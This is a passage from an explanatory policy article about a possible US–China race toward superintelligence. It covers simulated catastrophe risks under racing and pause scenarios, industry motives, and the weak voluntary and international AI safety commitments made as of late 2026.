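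They also question whether China is racing at all. Its public statements and behaviour don't clearly suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first, and the United States has itself loosened its controls on selling chips to China. Talk of a race could start one if each country races mainly because it thinks the other is. But a government could keep such a project secret, and Chinese companies have announced ambitious plans. Soon after the call for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the head of Alibaba had a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

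Supporters of a lead also argue that it would improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals can give up some of its lead to take precautions, while one that is level with them can't. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would let the United States get that far ahead, and that an American government would then choose to give up some of its lead for safety. The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to do so.

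Gan's simulations give some support to each side. In them, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone stops for 12 months at the start and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, because the leader resumes just before the follower catches up. But a rule that makes researchers use older models, which is similar to Amodei's waiting period, raises it to 87%. Such a rule slows the leader most when its AI is already powerful, so the follower ends up with equally powerful AI and takes fewer precautions.

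These results depend on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes. Without that assumption, a catastrophe is almost certain if both countries race, and still 94% likely after the leader's 12-month pause. The results are a reason to design a speed limit carefully, but they are poor evidence of how large the risk is.

Another objection is that restraint would benefit the companies that propose it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI company, complained that rules for the most advanced developers favour those that can afford large legal teams, and let them keep new competitors out. He also asked who would restrain the officials with the power to shut down an AI project. Both concerns are reasonable. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would spare small companies at first, but would make it more expensive for them to catch up.

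We can't judge which side is right by who stands to gain, though, because companies also profit from talk of a race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a tougher contest with China comes from the technology industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic, which he says is racing towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example on the way, and so pushing its competitors to go faster too. Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, so Anthropic's delay is unlikely to slow the whole industry unless others join it.

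### What governments have accepted

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times, but he didn't say what the guardrails would be. The remark commits neither country to anything, so it falls below the lowest step on the scale of sacrifice, where states promise to notify each other.

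The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, contains more demanding commitments, but they come from companies. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the accord isn't specific to superintelligent systems, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These voluntary commitments might make a later treaty easier, because auditors would learn how to check an AI company's work, but the United States itself has given up nothing.

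The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an international agreement of the least demanding kind. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States and China, the two countries that most need to warn each other, have not signed it.

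On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). How much power states would give up under the proposed framework depends on what the overseers could do. A body that only published reports would require states to give up very little power. One that could enter data centres and stop a training run would be among the most demanding proposals, alongside the Baruch Plan, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would probably want a veto over it.

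Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could begin by sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, neither country today would benefit if the other lost control of a superintelligence. But sharing AI control research could carry a military risk that sharing permissive action links did not, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to an army, while the links didn't make warheads more powerful.
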